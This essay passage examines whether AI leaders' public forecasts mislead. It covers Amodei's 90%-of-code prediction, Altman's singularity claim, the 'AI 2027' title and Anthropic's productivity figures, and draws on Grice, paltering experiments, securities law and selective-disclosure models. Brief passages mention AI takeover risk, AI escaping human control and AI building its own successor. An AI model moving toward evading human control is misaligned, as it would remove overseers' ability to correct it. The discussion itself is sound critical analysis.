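Amplification involves neither kind of indifference when an accurate picture is part of the effect that the speaker wants. If Amodei was right that most people underestimated the benefits of AI, and wanted his 2024 essay to correct that, the effect he was after was a more accurate view. A speaker like this would want to know if listeners had misunderstood her, and would correct them even when the misunderstanding was flattering. (Someone who wants her audience to be wrong isn't indifferent to their picture either, but she is deceiving them.)

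### Signs that outsiders can look for

Outsiders can't inspect a speaker's reasons, but indifference to truth should show in what he says over time. The most direct test is whether he would have made the claim if the evidence had pointed the other way. Stokke and Fallis proposed a slightly different test, which changes the speaker's belief but keeps the evidence the same. A wishful thinker passes their test because he would stop making the forecast if he stopped believing it, but he fails the evidence test because no evidence would change his mind. According to Cova, the philosophers Andrew Johnson and Victor Moberger count such people as bullshitters because they are negligent about the truth, even though they aren't indifferent to it.

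Usually nobody can know what a speaker would have said in other circumstances. But sometimes new evidence counts against a claim, and people can see whether the speaker changes what he says.

It also helps to ask whether the claim is specific enough to turn out false. A forecaster who doesn't care whether he is right has nothing to gain from explaining what would prove him wrong. Vagueness is only weak evidence of indifference, though, because honest people are also vague about things they half understand.

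If a definite forecast fails, outsiders can see whether the forecaster admits it. Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, argues that bullshitters are indifferent to their responsibility for what they say, whereas liars have to accept it. She thinks bullshitters get away with this because people tolerate it, to a degree that depends on the context, how the speaker constructs the claim, and his social position. A famous executive talking to a friendly interviewer is probably tolerated a good deal. Admitting a mistake in front of that audience has a downside for him, so it is good evidence that he cares whether he was right. Silence is weaker evidence that he doesn't care, because a careful forecaster may be too proud to bring up a mistake.

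### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of the code.

This forecast was fairly easy to check because it had a number and a deadline in September 2025, and it concerned something Amodei's own company could measure. If he hadn't cared about being right, he could have made a grander prediction for 2035 at much less risk. He also limited the forecast, saying that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

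The prediction's main defect was that he didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took him to mean all code and asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, how the prediction had held up. Claude gave it an F. It cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, read the forecast more charitably in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, taking it to be about Anthropic alone. He wrote a little over seven months after the forecast and relied on private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public remarks. He thought AI wrote about 90% of the merged code (code accepted into a shared code base) on a minority of the company's teams, but about 50% across the whole company. He thought counting throwaway scripts would bring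 the company's share closer to 90%, but doubted Amodei's listeners had these in mind.

Greenblatt also estimated how wrong the forecast was. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and he read it as roughly a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. He expected it to take nine to fifteen months instead. He had predicted that Amodei would miss the deadline, and he guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given what happened slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. That is a modest error for a forecast about such a fast-moving technology.

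Amodei's later remarks are harder to defend. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic and that people had thought his prediction was wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The following month Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, interviewed him on stage. Amodei said that some people thought the prediction was wrong but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* left out that qualification.

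If Greenblatt's estimate is right, Amodei made the claim despite evidence against it. He did correct himself when Benioff pressed him, which someone wholly indifferent to the truth wouldn't have done. But he never plainly said that he had missed the deadline. Greenblatt thought Amodei probably had only a vague sense of the real figure and had expressed it in a misleading way. That would make him a little like Pascal when she compared herself to a run-over dog, except that Amodei ran the company and could have asked for the figure.

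Other people at Anthropic have also used the figure loosely. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, Claude Code, said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But in its June statement, Anthropic said only that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. The two figures may have been counted differently. But Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share of merged code had passed 90% by then, so on that measure the forecast had probably still not come true eight months after the deadline.

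By then the direction of the forecast looked much better than its timing. John Gruber had set a calendar reminder to revisit it after a year, expecting to laugh at it. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that his main mistake was being "too facile".

So the forecast doesn't look like bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Amodei's later statements about how it had turned out come closer. Greenblatt worried more about Amodei not admitting he was wrong than about him making overly aggressive predictions. Part of Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends on people trusting what it says about its systems, and Greenblatt feared that the company would be equally slow to admit a mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. He takes the danger seriously, and put the chance that AI systems take over the world within ten years at about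 20%. He also worried that his criticism would discourage executives from making specific predictions, since they could avoid having to admit errors by not giving dates.

Cova's definition raises a different worry. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Someone who heard "90% of the code" and pictured a company run by a tenth of its programmers would find the claim much less interesting after looking into it. Amodei's remark about what programmers would still have to do partly answers this objection, but few people who repeated the forecast included the remark.

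### Altman and the singularity

In January 2025, amid excited rumours online, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and would not release it the following month. He asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. A chief executive who only wanted excitement wouldn't have written this, although Altman might also have wanted to prevent disappointment with whatever OpenAI did release. AGI is a vague term, but the claim was definite, because everyone would have known Altman was wrong if OpenAI had announced AGI in February.

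By the summer of 2026 Altman believed that humanity had reached the singularity, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The magazine describes the singularity as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Musk had announced it a few weeks before Altman, and in May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that humanity was in its "foothills". Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, saw no reason to take these claims seriously, because "none of them has actually defined what they mean".

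If Marcus is right, it isn't clear what evidence against Altman's claim would look like, so nobody can ask whether Altman would have made the same claim despite such evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the difficulty worse by likening entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the point of no return while everything still seems the same. If the comparison holds, an ordinary day at work is no evidence that the singularity hasn't happened.

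Marcus also said that "no matter how you slice it", we aren't there yet. He can hold both views, since an undefined claim may still be false on every reasonable definition, but then he has to supply the definitions. He offered some, arguing that technology has not grown beyond human control, because people could still shut AI down if they wanted to, and that the age of abundance Musk keeps promising hasn't arrived. Marcus added that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI often quietly rehire people, which is evidence about how useful AI is at work more than about whether AI is improving itself.

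The technology executive Robert Szczerba thought Altman might be right that a "gentler singularity" was under way, in which AI steadily changes work and research, but he saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. OpenAI's September announcement fits that view, since the company's automated research intern works under human direction.

Cohen had noticed the same pattern among followers of the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser. As Cova quotes him, some of their theses could be read in only two ways, one "true but uninteresting" and the other interesting but obviously false, and readers who didn't separate the two thought they had learned an interesting truth. The gentler singularity is interesting, but much less dramatic than the word "singularity" suggests. A listener who accepts Altman's claim because AI is obviously changing research may come away believing that machines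 are escaping human control.

None of this shows that Altman was insincere or had stopped caring about the evidence. AI improved a great deal between the two remarks, so someone who followed the evidence closely would probably have become more excited too. But anyone could have checked his January claim within weeks, whereas he has not said what would show that the later one is wrong.

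## How a statement its speaker believes can still mislead

Listeners take in more than the literal meaning of what they hear. They also wonder why the speaker said that and not something else, and they usually assume she is trying to be helpful. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to say as much as is needed, to say only what they have evidence for, to stay on the subject and to be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for something the speaker could have meant that would make it helpful. Grice called this implied meaning a conversational implicature.

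In Paul Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher praises the pupil's English and regular attendance and says nothing else. The reader assumes that the teacher knows the pupil's work and knows she wants to hear about it, so she infers that he is unwilling to write down his opinion of it. She concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. If the pupil is brilliant, the letter has misled her even though every sentence in it is true.

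A forecast can mislead in the same way. Suppose an interviewer asks the head of a laboratory when she expects AI to design its own successor, and she replies that it could happen by 2028. She puts the chance of that at 10%, and her median is 2036. The interviewer assumes that she knows more about it than he does and that, since he asked what she expects, she would have named a later year if she had one in mind. He reasonably concludes that she expects it in about 2028, eight years earlier than her median.

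Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. With only a few more words, the laboratory head could have said, "It could happen by 2028, but I'd bet on the mid-2030s."

### Lying and misleading

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes what a speaker says from what the speaker conveys. A liar says something she believes is false, while someone who misleads may say only true things and rely on the listener to draw a false conclusion. In one of Saul's examples, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is all right. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was well, but knows he has since been killed. If the doctor answers that her son was fine yesterday, he misleads her but doesn't lie.

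Saul argues that, contrary to a common view, misleading someone with a true statement is generally no better than lying, because the speaker is trying to produce the same false belief either way. Suppose a host wants to poison a guest who has a peanut allergy, so he cooks the food in peanut oil and truthfully says he put no peanuts in it. He behaves no better than if he had lied. Defenders of the distinction reply that a misled listener drew the conclusion himself and so shares the responsibility. But a victim's carelessness doesn't usually excuse the person who took advantage of it. Saul allows for exceptions such as a courtroom, where it is a lawyer's job to ask follow-up questions. An interviewer can also ask them, but people who later read the headline can't.

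### The paltering experiments

Paltering is psychologists' term for using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying and from staying silent while someone else makes a mistake. The paper's opening example is Bill Clinton's answer in January 1998 to a question about Monica Lewinsky. He said there "is not a sexual relationship", which was true because it had ended months earlier.

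Researchers asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how they misled people when they negotiated. 52% said they paltered, meaning they misled people with true statements, in some or most of their negotiations, but only 21% said they lied outright that often. Almost a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied.

In an online experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Everyone could tell the truth, which gave them a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus. Half of them could also lie by saying the car had never had problems, which raised the chance to 80%. The others could palter, or mislead with a true statement, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. This raised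 the chance to only 60%. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71% of the people who could palter did so, while 55% of those who could lie did. The participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie.

The people they misled were less forgiving. In a third experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. Each negotiated face to face with a buyer secretly working for the researchers. When the students asked whether the buyer planned a commercial development, some buyers admitted it, some lied, and some answered, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

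| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price | Buyer's honesty, once the sellers knew the truth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering deceived the sellers nearly as well as lying did. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. Their willingness to negotiate with the same buyer again then fell by about two points on a seven-point scale, whether he had paltered or lied. An online version with 155 people gave similar results. Rogers and colleagues conclude that palterers and their targets judge the same act differently, because palterers think about whether their words were true and targets think about having been misled. They also found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct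 question.

With fewer than thirty sellers in each group, the face-to-face experiment could easily have missed a real difference between how people judge palterers and how they judge liars. The researchers had also trained the buyers to deceive, whereas a forecaster may not realise what her audience is inferring, though the audience is misled either way. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, argue that paltering works by breaking the norms of communication, and that people who only want to inform others can do it inadvertently.

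### How an honest forecast goes wrong

The laboratory head in the interview gave an early date instead of her median, and she said "could" without giving a probability. The two often go together. Either would have been harmless if she had supplied the missing median or probability. If she had said "There is a 10% chance by 2028," the interviewer would have known how much weight to put on the date.

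"Could" can also make a forecast sound weaker than the speaker's real view. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark said it was "more likely than not" that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A month later, in the June statement, he and Favaro wrote only that this "could come sooner" than most institutions were ready for. By Grice's reasoning, a reader will assume that someone who says "could" isn't in a position to say "probably will", but Clark believed he was. There may have been a good reason for the weaker wording, since Favaro or others at Anthropic may not have shared his odds. Even so, someone who read only the statement would have underestimated how soon Clark expected this to happen.

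Speakers also drop the conditions on which a forecast depends. Favaro and Clark wrote that in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, but in the previous sentence they had made this projection depend on the trend continuing. Anyone who quotes only the later sentence turns an extrapolation into a prediction. Favaro and Clark dropped a condition themselves when they wrote that the length of tasks AI can "reliably complete" was doubling about every four months. They explain in a footnote that the measure, from METR, counts a system as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, and that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. The similar trend supports their claim about the doubling time, but few people would call a system reliable if it failed half the time.

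A company with many true numbers can lead with the most striking one. Anthropic regularly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, the company's model made the code run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But according to a footnote, the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the code had to begin with, and it isn't a speed-up in real training.

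Finally, a speaker can use a term in a weak sense that listeners may take in a stronger one. For example, an executive might announce that recursive self-improvement has begun without adding that people are still in charge of it.

### The title of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed story about how AI might develop. In it, a fictional company automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superhuman AI by the end of the year.

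The title of AI 2027 suggests an earlier median forecast for AGI than any of its authors held when it was published. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. His co-authors' medians were later, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They chose 2027 because it was roughly the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and a smaller chance in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 77% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it, and her median is 2030.

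Some critics attacked the basis for the dates. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that one of the growth curves in the group's timeline model would predict superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI already was. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the group later replaced the model.

Others objected to the title. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, replied that the authors should change the name, or at least do more than add a footnote. That month the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

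AI 2027 tells a story, which has to be set at a particular time, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. The forecasters also published probability distributions alongside the story, so they weren't hiding their uncertainty. But many more people saw the title than looked at the distributions, and a group of forecasters who put a year in a title should expect people to read it as their forecast. The year in the title was only one year earlier than Kokotajlo's own forecast, but it was much further from Lifland's.

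### Anthropic's figures for code and output

In the third paragraph of the June statement, Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic's engineers now shipped, on average, eight times as much code each quarter as in 2021 to 2025. They gave this as an example of AI already accelerating AI development. Later in the statement, they compared the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 instead, and wrote about the "typical engineer". These differences matter a little. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so including all of 2025 in the baseline would make the ratio smaller than eight. The figure is also an average, which a few very prolific engineers could pull up, so it may not describe a typical engineer.

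Just after the second mention of the figure, they cautioned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

They also reported that in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower". They explained in a footnote that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and that METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In one METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

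The staff were using a much better model than those developers, and measurements can also understate the gain from AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that between 30% and 50% of the developers in a newer study were withholding some tasks from it because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, so its estimate of the gain was probably too low.

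Anthropic had already published a fourfold figure in April, in its technical report on Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. It might mean that staff would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI. In that case, the value of their work might have grown much less than fourfold, because without AI they would have chosen different tasks. Or it might mean that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt said that if he believed the second reading, his median for the full automation of coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. His own guess was that AI was as useful as having everyone work about 1.55 times as fast. The June statement was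 a little clearer because it specified that respondents had compared their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, didn't dispute the code figures and called the progress real. But he thought the statement was "to some degree" a bait and switch, because Anthropic warned about humans losing control of AI when it had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control".

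Favaro and Clark had written that AI could not yet design its own successor and was still weak at choosing goals, so they didn't pass off progress in coding as an ability to direct research. They did connect the two by arguing that Claude's research judgment was improving. They took 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the newest model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement is some evidence that AI is learning to direct research, but it is much weaker than the evidence about coding, so Marcus was right that the frightening part of the statement has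 the least support.

### How large the gain could be

A gain can be large even if the figure given for it is too high. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more valuable a researcher's total output would be if she produced eight times as much code. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

Kwa started with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula from economics. If a researcher used to spend a share β of her time coding, and her code output rises by a factor of M while everything else stays the same, the value of her work rises by a factor of M to the power β. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If AI raised their code output eightfold, it would have made each of them about 2.83 times as productive, which is the square root of 8.

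This formula makes an assumption about how far extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa found that changing this assumption made little difference, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is a poor substitute, they will spend less time coding, so it would take a coding speed-up of about 23 times to explain the eightfold increase in output. That would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough. The overall gain is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases. When he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

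Kwa thought the real gain was probably above twofold, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. If it was lower, he thought the most plausible reasons were that AI writes longer code for the same job, that it produces a lot of code nobody much needs, and that researchers write too much code because it has become fun. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough estimate he took from an earlier METR study, the gain is between 1.84 and 2.08.

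His colleague Nate Rush gave the objections more weight. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, there is only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula would then give a gain of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess. The result also depends heavily on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa based on what people he asked found reasonable. If they spent only a third of their time on it, the simplest formula gives the cube root of 8, a twofold gain, even if every line of the new code is as good as the old. On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his first estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

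None of these figures measures how much Anthropic's AI progress has sped up, which also depends on computing power. In April the company said the speedup due to AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Kwa thinks both could be right. Using Greenblatt's formula, he calculated that making researchers 2.83 times as productive would speed up research and development by only about 1.77 times. An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with a real gain of two or three times per researcher and a speedup of less than twofold, and Anthropic opened with the eightfold figure, the largest of the three.

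### Whether a caveat cures a headline

A caveat corrects what a statement implies only for people who read the caveat. Anyone who read the June statement to the end learned that the eightfold figure was too high. But the opening presented the figure as an example of AI accelerating AI development, so someone who stopped there would reasonably take it as the size of the speedup.

Only some journalists passed the warning on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* left it out and introduced the figure with the sentence "The productivity gains are stark." HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* added that the company thought lines of code almost certainly overstated the gain. This took only half a sentence, so Favaro and Clark could have included it in their opening.

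Their caveat also had a weakness that moving it wouldn't have fixed. They told readers that eight was too high but didn't estimate the right number. Without another figure, a reader may knock off a little and settle on six or seven, while Kwa's central estimate is less than a third of eight.

But the caveat is good evidence that they weren't trying to deceive careful readers. They also used a stricter measure of the share of code that Claude writes than the company's leaders had used in public, and reported over 80% where the leaders had said 90% or more. Someone who wanted only the most impressive numbers would have left out both the caveat and the stricter measure.

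### What the law requires of a sincere opinion

Companies that sell shares often tell investors what they believe, so American courts have had to decide whether sincerity is a defence under securities law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). When Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, offered shares to the public, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, but they didn't claim that Omnicare had been insincere.

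A company files a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. The law lets buyers sue if that document contains an untrue statement of fact or leaves out a fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A chief executive who sincerely says she believes her televisions have the sharpest picture on the market is telling the truth about her belief, even if a rival has launched one with a sharper picture.

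But Kagan rejected Omnicare's further argument that a sincere opinion can never mislead by omission. Reasonable investors assume that an opinion has a suitable basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer, or has ignored its lawyers' advice, the statement will mislead investors about how it reached that view. Kagan added that a more specific opinion suggests a more thorough investigation. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who says that AI will automate research by March 2028 implies that she has more evidence than one who says "soon".

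The Court limited this rule. A company doesn't have to mention every fact against its opinion, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer when six senior colleagues approved. Investors who sue must identify particular facts the company left out, and courts must read the opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it. A caveat elsewhere in the same document can therefore protect a company. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

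Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the Court about false statements but thought it had gone too far on omissions. He argued that someone who relies on an expert's opinion assumes only that the expert did as much checking as the expert thought necessary. He would therefore have asked whether the company believed its basis was adequate, not whether a reasonable investor would agree. That test would give investors little protection from an executive who sincerely but carelessly believes his own forecast. Kagan's rule fits such forecasts better, because outsiders can't examine the internal evidence and have to assume that the executive has.

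*Omnicare* interprets a law about registration statements, so it doesn't directly govern a blog post like Anthropic's. The decision also leaves open whose knowledge counts as the company's, which matters when employees disagree.

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a public company's forecast or other forward-looking statement if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without fearing a lawsuit whenever a forecast proved wrong. Some appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker knew it was false.

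The Act does not protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when investors have the least experience judging a company's promises. That exclusion covers forecasts in the prospectus for Anthropic's listing, although courts may still consider prominent warnings under an older doctrine. The June statement was unprotected for another reason, because the Act covers only companies that already have to file regular public reports, and Anthropic didn't yet. The Act would not have protected the eightfold figure in any case, because that was a claim about what Anthropic's engineers were already doing.

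## How choosing which honest forecasts to publicize distorts the picture

A company can mislead people about what its staff expect by choosing which employees the public hears from, even if every forecast is honest. It could do this while avoiding every fault in the Anthropic and "AI 2027" examples, with employees who name their median dates, attach probabilities and put their caveats in the first line. Choosing employees this way is selective disclosure, which means releasing some true information and holding back the rest because of the impression each part gives.

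### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, each with a median forecast for when AI will fully automate AI research. The middle forecast is six years from now. The late forecasts stretch out much further than the early ones, so a lognormal distribution describes them well, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.8, so about two-thirds of the employees have forecasts between 2.7 and 13 years.

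The press office wants to create excitement, so it books interviews only for the 100 people with the shortest forecasts, a tenth of the staff. The typical member of this group is at the 5th percentile of the whole staff. On a bell curve, that is 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so her forecast is 6 × e^(−1.645 × 0.8), or about 1.6 years.

She believes this figure and explains how unsure she is. But a listener who takes the interviewees for a random sample will conclude that the typical employee expects automated research in 1.6 years, when the typical employee's forecast is actually six. Hearing more interviews makes the mistake worse. The tenth of employees with the shortest forecasts all give figures below about 2.2 years, so after twenty interviews the listener will also think that nearly all the staff agree.

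A listener who knows how the press office chose its interviewees can correct for it. She multiplies 1.6 by e^(1.645 × 0.8), which is about 3.7, and recovers the middle forecast of six years. She also has to know how widely opinions vary, because if the standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same quotation would imply a middle forecast of only about 3.1 years. The table gives the middle forecast, in years, that she should infer from "1.6 years" under different assumptions.

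| Whom the interviewees represent | Spread of 0.4 | Spread of 0.8 | Spread of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole staff | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The faster half | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| The fastest tenth | 3.1 | 6.0 | 11.6 |

Proof that the interviewees are sincere doesn't help her choose between these numbers. She needs the distribution of staff forecasts as well.

If the laboratory feared new regulation, its press office might instead publicize the tenth of staff with the longest forecasts, who typically expect automated research to be about 22 years away. The public would then think most of the staff expect it much later than they do.

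### When a sceptical audience can force disclosure

The listener could assume the worst about whatever the laboratory leaves out. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this works when a seller can keep quiet about the quality of his goods but can't lie about it. In his example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a label says "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. Knowing that buyers will think this way, the seller does best to print the exact number. Grossman concluded that even a monopolist who will never see his customers again can't mislead them.

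In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad for the product, so the salesman discloses everything.

The same reasoning could apply to the invented laboratory if everyone knew that it had surveyed its staff and wanted to seem to be progressing fast. Suppose it announced that at least a tenth of them expected automated research within 2.2 years. Readers should conclude that the share is exactly a tenth, since a laboratory with a fifth would have said so. If it kept the survey secret, readers would assume an even smaller share, so it might as well publish the results.

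The public usually doesn't know whether a company has asked its staff for forecasts, whereas the apple buyers know that the seller has counted his apples. A company's silence may only mean that it never asked. Economists have since found that this kind of uncertainty can prevent full disclosure, because a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news.

The apple buyer can also count the apples when he gets home. Milgrom pointed out that his result requires a buyer who can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't verify that claim when a company reports its staff's opinions. If the company published a survey, they would have to trust that it had asked a fair sample and printed all the answers.

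Another problem with applying Grossman's argument to forecasts is that his buyers all want more apples, so they agree on what the worst case is. Audiences for forecasts may not agree, since an early date for automated research may attract investors and alarm legislators. A sceptic who doesn't know which audience the company has in mind can't tell whether to assume the hidden forecasts are later or earlier.

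Grossman argued that when a product's quality is too hard to check, such as how well a car is built, the seller can offer a warranty, because anyone can see whether the car breaks down. Buyers should be suspicious if the warranty is less than complete. An executive could similarly bet money on a forecast date, because anyone can see whether the event has happened by then. The bet would show that he stood behind the date, but not what his colleagues thought.

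Selection doesn't always mislead. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data, and the salesman shows him the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how the salesman chose and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he saw. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that consumers and voters can benefit when firms or campaigners choose what to tell them. Whether they do depends partly on how much the firms or campaigners compete and how wary their audiences are.

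### Genuine results and a false conclusion

Many people are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) studies what happens when people respond rationally to each piece of evidence but ignore how someone selected it. Its example is the American tobacco industry, which promoted independent research that suited it. In 1954 the industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising favourable findings about smoking.

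A computer model simulates scientists comparing an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it on a number of patients and share the results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who run no tests, start out doubting the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the results but passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. The propagandist doesn't make up any results, and none of the scientists is biased.

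The propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from when studies are small. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and a scientist tries it on ten patients, there is about a 26% chance that it will help fewer than five of them. With twenty scientists each running such a study, the propagandist can expect about five misleading results in each round. If each study had 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand studies would be misleading.

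In many of Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when studies were larger and when the new treatment was much better than the old one. If they kept listening to the same number of scientists, they often did worse when there were more scientists in the field, because the propagandist had more misleading results to share. Part of his influence came from repetition, since policymakers could hear the same result from both a scientist and him. Without this double counting he had less influence, but the pattern was similar.

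Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs his own studies and publishes only the ones that suit him. His best plan is to make each study as small as possible. If he ran 1,000 studies of one patient each, he could publish the 450 or so failures and omit every success. But sharing other people's results was often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

An AI company that runs many small internal tests could similarly publish only the flattering results. Anthropic wasn't entirely selective in this way in its June statement, which reported how rarely Claude improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already good.

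### Supporting researchers whose views suit the funder

A company can also influence what experts say by giving resources to people who already hold views that suit it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, some cardiologists judged these drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks to find out. A group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years and cost far more.

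Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. These researchers published many papers, and some later wrote textbooks and advised the regulator. When one of them, Robert Winkle, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, if not hundreds of thousands.

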